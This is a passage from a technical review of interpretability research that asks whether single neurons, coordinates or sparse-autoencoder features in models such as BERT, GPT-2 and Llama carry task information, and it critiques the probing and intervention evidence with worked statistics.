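| AG News (business or sport) | 2 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia (company or athlete) | 2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 60.9 |
| MNLI | 3 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 40.5 | 32.2 |
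| Tweet sentiment | 3 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 48.3 |

On all five two-class tasks, the top neuron comes within half a point of the prompted model. Two of these tasks are easier than the original versions, because Wang and colleagues kept only two of the four topics in AG News and two of the 14 in DBpedia.

The method picks from about 4.7 million combinations of neuron and prompt vector, and it defines predictivity on the same development examples it uses for ranking. But the development sets are large enough that the best of that many uninformative combinations would score only about 52% on SST-2 and 54% on IMDB. Selection could therefore explain why some neurons score a few tenths of a point higher than the model, but not their overall accuracy.

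Tweet sentiment is the clear failure, although Wang and colleagues describe the neurons as comparable to prompt tuning on every task. Their chance level of 33.3% makes the result look better than it is. The network with random weights scored 48.3% in all five trials, so it probably gave the same answer to every tweet, and 48.3% is probably the share of tweets with the most common label. Measured from that baseline, the two neurons keep only 35% of the prompted model's gain.

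### Trained prompts also learn the labels

RoBERTa's weights stay frozen in this experiment, but prompt tuning adjusts 127 × 768 = 97,536 numbers to help the model give the right label, so some of the separation between the classes may come from the prompts. The hand-written prompt is therefore the stricter test. With it, a single unit still classifies topic almost perfectly, and its accuracy on sentiment is 83.3% on SST-2 and 75.1% on IMDB. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy drops to 40.5%, not far above guessing.

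Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely form in pre-training. This is convincing for topic and sentiment. For MNLI, much of the neurons' accuracy seems to come from the trained prompts, perhaps because they make the model carry out a comparison at the prompt positions that it otherwise would not.

They also checked whether the neurons merely track the words that the model has to fill in. They replaced words like "Positive" with random words, repeated the prompt tuning and ranked the neurons again. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.87, so the choice of words made little difference. All these scores come from sentences similar to those in training, so they don't show how well the neurons would do on text from another source.

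### Adding noise to skill neurons

Wang and colleagues tested whether predictive neurons matter to the model by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to neurons' activations. They added noise to more and more neurons, either starting with the most predictive or in random order. Accuracy fell much faster on all seven tasks when they started with the most predictive neurons. Adding noise to the top-ranked neurons for SST-2 and IMDB also reduced accuracy on tweets more than adding it to the top-ranked neurons for unrelated tasks.

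The neurons found with prompts also mattered in models adapted by two other methods, one that trains small added layers and one that trains only the bias terms. Both methods leave the neurons' weights unchanged.

The noise test disturbs progressively larger groups of neurons, so it shows that the top-ranked neurons matter as a group, not that the model depends on the single best one. The result also depends on the ranking measure. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked neurons by the "selectivity index" of Morcos and colleagues (2018), the top neurons mattered no more than random ones.

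In another experiment, they fixed 98% of the neurons in the top nine layers at their average activation, which left about 550 active, and trained the prompts again. Accuracy on tweet sentiment was 69.0%, compared with 70.0% for the intact model. Two neurons are too few for this task, but a few hundred are enough when the attention layers and the three lowest layers work normally.

### How many neurons a property needs

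Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023) studied this question for more than 100 properties of text in seven frozen Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k feed-forward neurons. One neuron is enough for a property if the probe does well at k = 1, but more are needed if accuracy keeps rising with k.

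They measured F1 instead of accuracy because most of their properties are rare. In their language data, about 11% of the texts are positive examples of a given language, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be 89% accurate but have an F1 of zero.

Single neurons were best at detecting the general context of a passage. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only in French text, in code in the programming language Go, or in US patent documents. One neuron in the billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, where the word is also common.

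Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 feed-forward neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the larger one probably has other neurons with a similar function.

For compound words such as "social security", many single neurons almost perfectly separated the full phrase from phrases that share only one of its words. But Gurnee and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the three respond to different unrelated phrases.

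This is an example of superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property. A single neuron's score can also depend heavily on the negative examples. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95 on the probing data, but titles made up less than half of its activations by raw count. Most of the rest were section headings.

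A low score for one neuron doesn't prove superposition, however. A model may have no neuron for athletes in general but separate neurons for footballers, basketball players and so on. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons of this kind, and most of them responded to everything about their sport, not just to players' names. (The ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.)

For some properties, no small set of neurons worked well. In telling true factual statements from false ones, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this large probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

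They also ran a form of the rotation control described earlier. On the compound words, they compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The neurons were more accurate, so these properties partly line up with the model's own neurons.

### Larger models do not always need fewer neurons

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as the models grew, but model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest properties, such as whether a word contains capital letters, classifiers using few neurons worked best in the smallest models.

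Gurnee and colleagues propose that model size has two opposing effects. A larger model can represent rarer properties, so a neuron for a profession may appear only above a certain size. A larger model can also split a broad property into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and emphasis in online posts. No single neuron in the large model would then respond to all words in capitals, although the model represents them in more detail.

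If this is right, a one-unit score may fall with model size because the researcher's label has become too broad for any one neuron, even if the model still represents the property.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

If properties are spread over combinations of neurons, a researcher can try to learn the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x from a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual form of this list:

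f = g(W(x − b) + c),

where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned constants, and g is typically a function that replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of f is a dictionary feature.

With this g, a feature exceeds a positive cut-off exactly when the projection of x on one row of W is large enough, so a threshold on one feature amounts to a threshold on one direction of x. The autoencoder learns its directions without labels, so a good feature is better evidence than a direction fitted to the labels. But there are many features to choose from. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used have eight times as many features as the vector has coordinates, or 32,768 for their model. The best of that many uninformative features would score about 57% on the 872 validation sentences of SST-2.

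A single feature can also miss part of its concept through feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, one feature might respond to words beginning with "s" and another only to "snake". When "snake" appears, the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature if the "snake" feature also represents the first letter, so the general feature does not activate. If a feature misses a fifth of the positive examples in this way and never responds to a negative one, its accuracy on a balanced task is 90%, even if the model represents the property perfectly.

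According to Arora and colleagues, supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries in practice. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a study of factual knowledge, reports higher interpretability scores for features than for neurons, but a unit can be easy to describe and still classify a dataset poorly.

### A direction that matches the full probe

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used a single direction to separate mathematics problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. The dataset has 200 examples of each kind. For every layer, Nabi took the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, averaged the vectors of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

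d = average over mathematics problems − average over factual questions.

A threshold on the projection onto d reached 99.75% accuracy on held-out examples in the best layer. A linear probe on all 1,024 coordinates also reached 99.75%.

A linear classifier for two classes is itself a threshold on one direction, however many sources of information it combines. The equal scores therefore don't show that the model avoids spreading the distinction over several directions, although Nabi takes them as evidence of this. It is more informative that d works so well, because nobody optimised it to classify. The difference between the averages is enough, without correcting for how the coordinates vary together.

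Nabi also tested what else could produce such a score. In a first version of the dataset, the mathematics problems were much longer than the questions, and prompt length alone gave about 96.5% accuracy. After Nabi matched the two groups by length, the accuracy from length alone fell to 64.75%. A classifier based on word frequencies still reached 96.00%, only 15 fewer correct examples out of 400 than the direction. With random labels, the probe scored 48.75%. Nabi warns against calling the direction a "reasoning neuron", since the two groups differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the kind of thinking they require.

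Nabi also compared the model with a published version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The best probe was still 99.50% accurate, but the separating directions differed from the original model's. The cosine similarity between the two sets of directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged about 0.45 over the layers.

Some of that movement may mean little, because many directions can separate groups that lie this far apart. Even within the original model, d and the probe's own direction had an average similarity of only about 0.85, and both classified almost perfectly. Nabi did not train the second model, so other differences in training could also have contributed to the movement.

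### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that a model needs to perform a task, rather than neurons that predict a label. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give a higher probability to "have" than to "has".

They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on this preference and kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. Then they set all other neurons to their average activation. Faithfulness is the share of the original preference that the circuit preserves:

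faithfulness = (preference with circuit only − preference with no neurons) / (preference of full model − preference with no neurons),

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit manages 3.8, and the model without neurons manages 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others alone. A complete circuit should leave almost no preference behind.

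About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. (Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately for each token position.) Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

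The circuit is a very small part of the model, but it still uses a couple of hundred neurons to choose between a singular and a plural verb in simple template sentences. A threshold on one neuron might well distinguish singular subjects from plural ones, but that is an easier task than producing the right verb.

### Which tasks one unit can handle

The skill-neuron results can be used to rank tasks roughly. The table below shows how much of the top neurons' gain over chance with trained prompts remains with a hand-written prompt. Chance is 50% for two-class tasks and 33.3% for MNLI. For tweets it is taken as 48.3%, which is probably the share of the most common class.

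| Task | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|
| Company or athlete (DBpedia) | 99% |
| Business or sport (AG News) | 94% |
| Sentiment of review sentences (SST-2) | 80% |
| Sentiment of full reviews (IMDB) | 60% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 42% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 17% |
| Three-way sentiment of tweets | 4% |

In the other studies too, frozen models do best on properties that apply to a whole passage. A passage's language, its subject and the mood of a review all affect a large share of the words that follow, so tracking them helps a model a lot in predicting text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such properties are useful enough to each get a dedicated neuron. A phrase like "social security" is relevant only briefly, and it can share neurons with other phrases because no two of them end at the same point in the text.

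The next word seldom depends on whether one sentence follows from another, so a model is unlikely to have that information readily available unless training rewards it. Fine-tuning and prompt training both do, which would explain why single units classify QNLI well in those two settings but poorly with a hand-written prompt.

Tweets fit this account less well, since their sentiment also affects the whole text. The third class may be the problem, because "neutral" covers everything from news to small talk, and one neuron has to separate all of it from both praise and complaint. The combined score doesn't show whether the neuron fails at this or at separating positive from negative.

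Coordinates may behave differently from neurons. Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the coordinates of each feed-forward layer's output vector, and those circuits had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of neurons. A sentiment neuron in a frozen model is therefore weak evidence that the same model has a sentiment coordinate. Running Rudman and colleagues' search on GPT-2 before fine-tuning would test this directly and show how much of the 91.69% on SST-2 depends on fine-tuning.

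## Does a high score show where task information is stored?

A high score shows that an observer can read the label from one coordinate. It doesn't show that the label is absent from the other coordinates, or that the model stores the knowledge it uses to answer in that one. Rudman and colleagues write that certain models "store task-specific knowledge in a 1-dimensional subspace", which could mean any of these three things.

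### Three meanings of "stored in one dimension"

The weakest meaning is that the coordinate reveals the label. Held-out accuracy is all the evidence this needs, and the GLUE experiment supplies it.

A stronger meaning is that only this coordinate contains information about the label. To show that, a researcher has to remove the coordinate and find that the remaining coordinates together can't predict the label. Rudman and colleagues didn't run this test, and their results count against the stronger claim. BERT has several coordinates that classify QNLI well, and GPT-2 probably has more than one good coordinate too. On QQP, GPT-2's principal outlier dimension scores 86.91% and its best coordinate scores 87.07%, so the two can't have been the same coordinate in every run.

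In the strongest sense, a coordinate stores task information if it holds the knowledge needed to work out the answer. A high score doesn't show this, because what the model has learned is in its weights, which stay the same from one sentence to the next, while the coordinate's value changes with every sentence. A last-layer value depends on every earlier layer, so its accuracy doesn't show which of those layers worked out the answer.

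GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions are the same for every task, so they can encode sentiment in one fine-tuned copy and paraphrase in another. The copies encode different information because their weights differ, so evidence about where that information is stored would have to come from changing the weights.

### Shared errors

If one coordinate is as accurate as all 768 together, the other 767 seem to add nothing. They may contain no information about the label, or they may contain some, but classifying with them produces errors on the same sentences.

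Take five coordinates that are each 80% accurate and let them vote. If they all fail on the same sentences, the vote is 80% accurate, and adding more coordinates of the same kind gains nothing. If their errors are independent, the vote fails only when at least three of them are wrong about the same sentence, and its accuracy is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 94.2%.

Five mediocre coordinates would then beat a single coordinate with 92% accuracy.

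Real coordinates lie somewhere in between. Suppose k coordinates each have accuracy Φ(z), and within each class the noise on any two of them has correlation ρ. Averaging them gives an accuracy of

Φ(z / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)).

BERT's best coordinate on QNLI is 89.66% accurate. The earlier estimate from Fukuhata and Kano's experiment was that about 17 coordinates are good classifiers. If all 17 were as accurate as the best one, their average would perform as follows.

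| Correlation of the noise | Accuracy of 17 coordinates together |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% |
| 0.9 | 90.8% |
| 1 | 89.7% |

The full model reaches only 90.11%. If its head combines the coordinates well, that implies a correlation of about 0.96 (or 0.95 with five good coordinates instead of 17). The good coordinates must therefore misclassify almost the same sentences, as we would expect if the network places some sentences in the wrong cluster.

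If one coordinate is nearly as accurate as all 768 together, that alone doesn't show that the coordinates share errors, because the other 767 could be useless. In BERT, other coordinates also classify well, so they must share errors.

### How few coordinates a task needs

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured how many coordinates a task can do without. They fine-tuned BERT and XLNet, a model of similar size, and took the classification token's vector from the embedding layer and all 12 layers above it. That gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers per input. (They call these numbers neurons, but they are coordinates in the sense used here.) They then ranked the coordinates using the weights of a linear classifier and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 97% of the accuracy. These are the results for BERT:

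| Task | Coordinates needed | Accuracy with all 9,984 | Accuracy with the small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 10 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| SST-2 | 30 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| QNLI | 40 | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| MRPC | 190 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| RTE | 320 | 69.7 | 68.6 |

RTE and MRPC need the most coordinates and have the fewest training examples. Information about their labels may be spread across more coordinates, but a coordinate ranking learned from a few thousand examples is also less reliable, so the search may have missed a smaller set that would suffice.

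Many other sets of ten coordinates might do as well on QQP as the ten that Dalvi and colleagues chose. They extracted only one small set per task, and they count a coordinate as redundant whether it duplicates another or is irrelevant to the task. Their result therefore doesn't show that the other 9,974 coordinates lack information about the task.

In another experiment, they looked for duplicates directly. Without using labels, they grouped coordinates whose values rise and fall together, kept one at random from each group, and trained new classifiers on those. In BERT this removed 85% of the coordinates, but average accuracy over 11 tasks only fell from 88.3% to 88.2%. BERT clearly has a lot of duplication. But the result doesn't rule out a label stored on a single unusual coordinate, because a coordinate unlike any other forms its own group and is always kept.

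The loosest grouping left 778 coordinates for SST-2, and accuracy fell to 56.5%. Perhaps most of the coordinates that carry sentiment were in the same few groups, so the random choice discarded nearly all of them. That would fit the shared-error explanation, although Dalvi and colleagues don't report which coordinates were in which group.

### Removing half the coordinates at random

If only one coordinate held the information about a label, deleting a random half of the embedding's coordinates would remove that information half the time. If 17 coordinates each held it, the chance of deleting all of them would be at most 1 in 2¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000. Random deletion is therefore a simple way to test whether only one coordinate holds the information, at least when a new classifier can learn from the remaining coordinates.

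*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) ran this experiment on six text encoders, models trained to produce general-purpose embeddings, and repeated the deletion ten times. On 12 classification datasets, the halved embeddings kept between 95.4% and 98.2% of the original score on average, and the results varied little between deletions. On retrieval, which means finding relevant documents, the weakest encoder kept 87.3%.

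These encoders were not fine-tuned on the classification tasks, so we can't infer from the result how GPT-2 would behave after fine-tuning on SST-2. But the result shows that embeddings can spread class information widely without training on the task's labels.

Researchers disagree about why so little performance is lost. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) found that some embeddings classify well using only their first several coordinates, and attributed this to redundancy. Takeshita and colleagues doubt that explanation. They followed models through training and found no strong relation between the average correlation among coordinates and the share of performance kept after deletion. Removing outlier dimensions made no noticeable difference in five of the six encoders and slightly improved retrieval in the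 sixth.

They suggest instead that many coordinates hurt classification. In one encoder, 430 of the 1,024 coordinates lowered the average classification score, so a random deletion removes harmful and helpful coordinates together. But removing any one coordinate changed that score only in the fourth decimal place. With effects this small, many coordinates could look harmful by chance.

Coordinates can also carry redundant information about the label when their average correlation is low. Suppose each coordinate is only 60% accurate and its noise is independent of the others'. The label accounts for about 6% of each coordinate's variance, so any two have a correlation of only 0.06. Yet 100 of them together would be 99.4% accurate, and a random 50 of those would still be 96.3% accurate.

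Classification tolerates compression unusually well. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) compressed text embeddings to eight bits per text. For one model, keeping two dimensions at four bits each gave better classification than keeping eight at one bit each, but the eight dimensions gave better results on clustering, retrieval and judging similarity. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also found that compression hurt retrieval and similarity more than classification. A class label takes very little space, much less than the many fine distinctions needed to find one document among thousands.

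Removing coordinates can harm text generation far more than multiple-choice answering. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the last-layer coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, along with the matching part of the layer that scores the next word. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to about 58% on multiple-choice questions, but from 76.4% to around 1% on school mathematics problems. A written solution requires many correct words in a row. If each word had a 97% chance of keeping the solution correct, a 100-word solution would succeed only about 5% of the time.

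The halved Llama kept 96.5% of its score on a reading-comprehension test, but this is weak evidence that it could still answer the questions. Llama and another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, both scored exactly 50.07% whichever half of the coordinates was missing. About half the questions in the test have no answer, so the halved models were probably scored as if they had declined every question.

### One coordinate can serve several classes

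A single coordinate can carry more than one kind of information. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, where "neurons" are coordinates.

For each class, they ranked the coordinates by average absolute value and kept the top 30%. In GPT-2, the sets for positive and negative IMDB reviews overlapped by more than 60%. They take this as evidence that single coordinates encode several concepts.

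That conclusion doesn't follow for a two-class task. A coordinate that is usually near +5 for positive reviews and near −5 for negative ones has a large absolute value in both classes, so it counts towards the overlap, even though a threshold works best on this kind of coordinate. A coordinate that is always near +5 would also count, but it would carry no information about sentiment.

The evidence is better for tasks with more classes. In news articles on four topics, a coordinate's values for each topic roughly follow a bell curve, and the curves can have different centres. Haider and colleagues assign each class the range

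[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinate's values for that class. One coordinate could then be low for sport, moderate for business and high for technology. Changing only the values within one topic's range did less damage to the other topics than changing the whole coordinate.

The paper describes the overlap between classes as limited, but the amount depends on the model and dataset. On the news topics, 52% of the comparisons in BERT showed less than 25% overlap. In GPT-2, only 23% did, and half showed more than 50% overlap. Many coordinates therefore hold some information about topic without separating the topics cleanly.

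These findings make it risky to call a coordinate "the sentiment coordinate" just because it classifies sentiment accurately. Its value may also vary with the review's topic or length, and high accuracy on sentiment wouldn't show that.

### Small subspaces of the weights

Rudman and colleagues cite *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) to support the idea that task information is stored in a low-dimensional subspace. But Zhang and colleagues studied subspaces of the model's weights, not of its activations.

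They first fine-tuned BERT in the normal way and saved its weights after each of 32 passes through the data. For each layer, they used the saved weights to find 32 directions that capture how the weights had moved. Then they started again from the pre-trained weights θ₀ and allowed each layer to change only along those directions:

θ = θ₀ + Vt,

where the columns of V are the directions and t is a list of 32 trainable numbers. (MNLI used 64.) The 12 layers have about 85 million weights between them, but only 12 × 32 = 384 numbers could vary.

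| What could change in the 12 layers | BERT, average over 8 GLUE tasks | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.13 | 85.43 |
| 32 directions from earlier fine-tuning | 81.21 | 84.40 |
| 32 random directions | 72.54 | 71.13 |
| Nothing | 69.81 | 57.04 |

The 384 numbers contain only part of what the model learned about a task. The directions came from an earlier full fine-tuning run on the same task, so they already contain much of what that run learned. Random directions worked far less well. The embedding layer and the classification head were also fully trainable.

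A small subspace can still involve many weights, since each of its directions can include all 7,087,872 weights in a layer. The result is therefore compatible with knowledge spread throughout the network, and it gives no reason to expect a single activation coordinate to contain the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also use "outlier dimension" differently, to mean a single weight that changes by an unusually large amount when the model trains in this subspace, not a coordinate with a large variance.

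Zeroing the most extreme of these weights in each layer had almost no effect. Zeroing about 0.3% of the layers' weights (roughly 255,000) reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.95% to 50.92% on SST-2 and from 84.46% to 68.38% on MRPC, which is the accuracy of always predicting each task's most common class. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights left accuracy at 91.79% on SST-2 and 84.46% on MRPC.

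Zhang and colleagues believe that these weights are crucial for bringing out task-specific knowledge. The experiment shows that the weights matter, but not that they are specific to a task. Setting a weight to zero removes its pre-trained value as well as any change from fine-tuning, and a network with general damage would also do no better than guessing. A more specific test would be to return only these weights to their pre-trained values and leave the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged. Another would be to zero the weights found for one task and measure how much performance drops on a different task.

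Even if these weights do hold task knowledge, they are spread across the model. A sample of the ten most extreme weights in each of the 12 layers included weights from both the attention and feed-forward parts. Three of the ten in the last layer were gains in the final normalisation step. These may be linked to outlier dimensions as Rudman and colleagues define them, but nobody seems to have checked whether they are the same coordinates.

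### Missing measurements

To test whether only the best coordinate stores the task information, a researcher would remove it and search again. The new search would find the second-best coordinate, so a ranked list of all 768 accuracies would already give the result, but Rudman and colleagues published exact figures only for the best coordinate and the principal outlier dimension. Training a linear classifier on the remaining 767 coordinates would be more informative. Donnelly and Roegiest ran a similar test by training a classifier without the sentiment neuron.

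The final normalisation step complicates that test. Before it applies the gains, it shifts the 768 values so that they add up to zero. If rᵢ is the value of coordinate i at that point, then

r₄₂ = −(the sum of all the other rᵢ).

A weighted sum of the other 767 coordinates reproduces coordinate 42, apart from rounding error, if no gain is zero. Strictly speaking, then, no single coordinate of such an embedding can hold information that the others together lack. A useful test would therefore limit the new classifier to, say, ten coordinates and record how far accuracy falls as the researcher removes more of the best ones.

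Repeating the search at every layer would show at which layer the answer first appears. The closest published results are from Dalvi and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on all 768 coordinates of each layer in fine-tuned BERT. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layer | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 50.9 | 49.5 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 52.7 |
| 1 | 78.4 | 59.7 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 52.7 |
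| 3 | 80.6 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 69.6 | 54.9 |
| 6 | 86.2 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| 9 | 90.5 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 83.3 | 63.2 |
| 12 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 91.1 | 87.3 | 66.1 |

The embedding layer does no better than guessing because the classification token starts with the same vector for every input. Sentiment is nearly as readable in layer 9 as in the final layer, while QNLI gains five or six points in the last three layers. In GPT-2, Haider and colleagues saw the classes begin to separate on individual coordinates around layers 5 and 6. A one-coordinate search at every layer would show whether label information builds up gradually on its final coordinate or moves there only in the last layers.

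The third comparison is between the same coordinate before and after fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues compared its variance but not its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the answer may differ between tasks. With BERT's 12 layers frozen, accuracy on SST-2 was 88.81%, about three points below full fine-tuning. On MRPC it was 69.66%, barely above the accuracy of always guessing "yes". Fine-tuning may therefore mostly move existing information onto a few coordinates on SST-2, while on MRPC it seems to need to teach the network how to compare two sentences.

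## Does the model use the coordinate when it decides?

The accuracy of a threshold on one coordinate doesn't show whether the model uses that coordinate, because the coordinate can match the model's answer almost perfectly even if the classification head doesn't use it. To find out, a researcher has to inspect the head's weights, or change the coordinate and see whether the prediction changes. Rudman and colleagues report neither check for the coordinates they thresholded. Experiments on other models show that only some readable directions control the output.

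### A readout shortcut with two coordinates

Suppose a network labels 92% of film reviews correctly and writes its verdict on both coordinates of a two-number embedding, as +2 for positive and −2 for negative. The head computes

score = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. A threshold on h₁ is 92% accurate, and so is a threshold on h₂. But changing the two values has very different effects.

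| Change to the embedding | Score | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | h₂ | 92% |
| Set h₁ to zero | h₂ | 92% |
| Set h₂ to zero | 0 | 50% |
| Take h₁ from a review with the opposite verdict | h₂ | 92% |
| Take h₂ from a review with the opposite verdict | −h₂ | 8% |

(With a score of zero, every review gets the same label, which is right half the time on a balanced task.)

Here h₁ is a readout shortcut. An observer can read the answer from it, but the model doesn't reach its decision that way.

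A model can also use a coordinate that doesn't predict the label on its own. Let h₁ be Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and let h₂ be the label (+1 or −1) plus the same noise. A head that computes h₂ − h₁ recovers the label perfectly. A threshold on h₁ is only 50% accurate, but setting h₁ to zero cuts the model's accuracy from 100% to 63% because the noise in h₂ no longer cancels. Searching for coordinates with high threshold accuracy would therefore miss h₁.

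### Contributions to a linear head's score

With a linear head, no intervention is necessary. The score is w·h + b, so coordinate i adds exactly wᵢhᵢ to it. Part of that may be the same for every input, so the useful quantity is how much the coordinate adds to the difference between the classes. If Δᵢ is the gap between the class averages on coordinate i, its share of the gap in the average score is

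qᵢ = wᵢΔᵢ / (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₇₆₈Δ₇₆₈).

For example, a coordinate with a gap of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. If the average scores of the two classes are 5 apart, the coordinate's share is 40%. The shares of all the coordinates add up to 100%, though some can be negative.

A readout shortcut has a share of zero. If 17 coordinates carry the label equally and the head uses all of them, each has a share of about 6%. Removing one coordinate would hardly affect accuracy in either case, so that result doesn't prove the coordinate is a shortcut, but you can tell the two cases apart from the head's weights.

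A rough calculation suggests that fine-tuned GPT-2 makes some use of its principal outlier dimension when it classifies. The dimension's standard deviation after fine-tuning is about 59. In the Hugging Face library, the standard GPT-2 classifier's head starts with random weights whose standard deviation is 0.02, so the difference between two classes' weights has a standard deviation of about 0.028. With a weight difference of that size, a change of one standard deviation in the coordinate would move the score by about 1.7, enough to take a prediction from 50% to 85% confidence. To keep that movement below 0.1, the weight difference would have to be smaller than 0.0017, and only about one head in 20 starts with one that small. This is only a reason to expect some use, because fine-tuning may have changed the weights and Rudman and colleagues don't say which head they used. The calculation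 also doesn't measure how much of the decision depends on the coordinate.

In BERT's standard classifier, the extra tanh layer makes the effect of one coordinate depend on the values of the others, so the coordinate has no single exact share of the output. The same is true for a coordinate in an earlier layer of any of these models. To measure the coordinate's effect in those cases, a researcher has to change its value and run the rest of the network.

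### Zero, mean and swapped values

The simplest intervention sets the coordinate to zero, which can be a drastic change if the coordinate is usually far from zero. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) describes a coordinate in the final layer of XLNet that averages 180, while the other coordinates average about −0.08.

Suppose a coordinate like this is 182 for positive reviews and 178 for negative ones, and the head subtracts 180 from it to get the score. There are three common ways to remove the label information from the coordinate.

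| Replacement | Value for a positive review | Value for a negative review | What the replacement removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | the label and the usual level of 180 |
| The coordinate's mean | 180 | 180 | the label |
| The value from a random review | 182 or 178 | 182 or 178 | the link between the value and this review |

Zeroing the coordinate gives every review a score of −180, so the model calls them all negative and its accuracy drops to 50%. Zeroing would have the same effect if the coordinate were 180 for every review and carried no information about sentiment. Replacing the value with the mean avoids this problem because it leaves a constant coordinate unchanged.

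The mean can still be an unusual value. If the coordinate's distribution has one peak for each class, the mean lies between the peaks, where few real examples fall, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. A value from another review is always realistic, but on a balanced task about half of randomly chosen reviews belong to the same class as the original, so substituting their values changes the coordinate little.

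### Swapping values between opposite classes

A stronger test replaces the coordinate's value with the value from an example of the opposite class. If the coordinate drives the decision, the model should give the opposite answer. Swapping values between examples of the same class is a good control, since it should have little effect.

For a linear head, we can predict the effect of replacing the coordinate from q, its share of the gap between the two classes' average scores. If those averages are scaled to +1 and −1, with the cut-off at zero, replacing the coordinate with its mean removes its contribution and moves the positive average from 1 to 1 − q. Replacing it with its average value in the other class reverses the contribution and moves the positive average to 1 − 2q.

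| Share of the score gap | Positive average after mean replacement | After a swap with the opposite class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

If a coordinate accounts for 60% of the gap between the classes' average scores, swapping in its value from the other class flips the average example, but replacing it with its mean does not. A researcher who measures only accuracy can therefore miss a large contribution. If the coordinate accounts for 30% of the gap, even the swap doesn't flip the average example, so researchers should report the change in the score as well as the number of changed answers.

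In earlier experiments, Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron's value during text generation, and the noise test on skill neurons directly changed whole groups of neurons. But nobody seems to have changed a single coordinate of a GLUE sentence embedding while leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

### Keeping only one coordinate

The reverse test keeps one coordinate and replaces all the others with their means. If the model still answers correctly, that coordinate is sufficient.

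With a linear head, a coordinate can pass this test even if it contributes very little to the score. If the average score is exactly zero and the other coordinates are set to their means, the sign of the score depends only on whether the remaining coordinate is above or below its own mean, however small its nonzero weight. The test then repeats the threshold experiment. For example, if the toy head gave h₁ a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, keeping only h₁ would give 92% accuracy, although h₁ would supply just 0.1% of the score gap.

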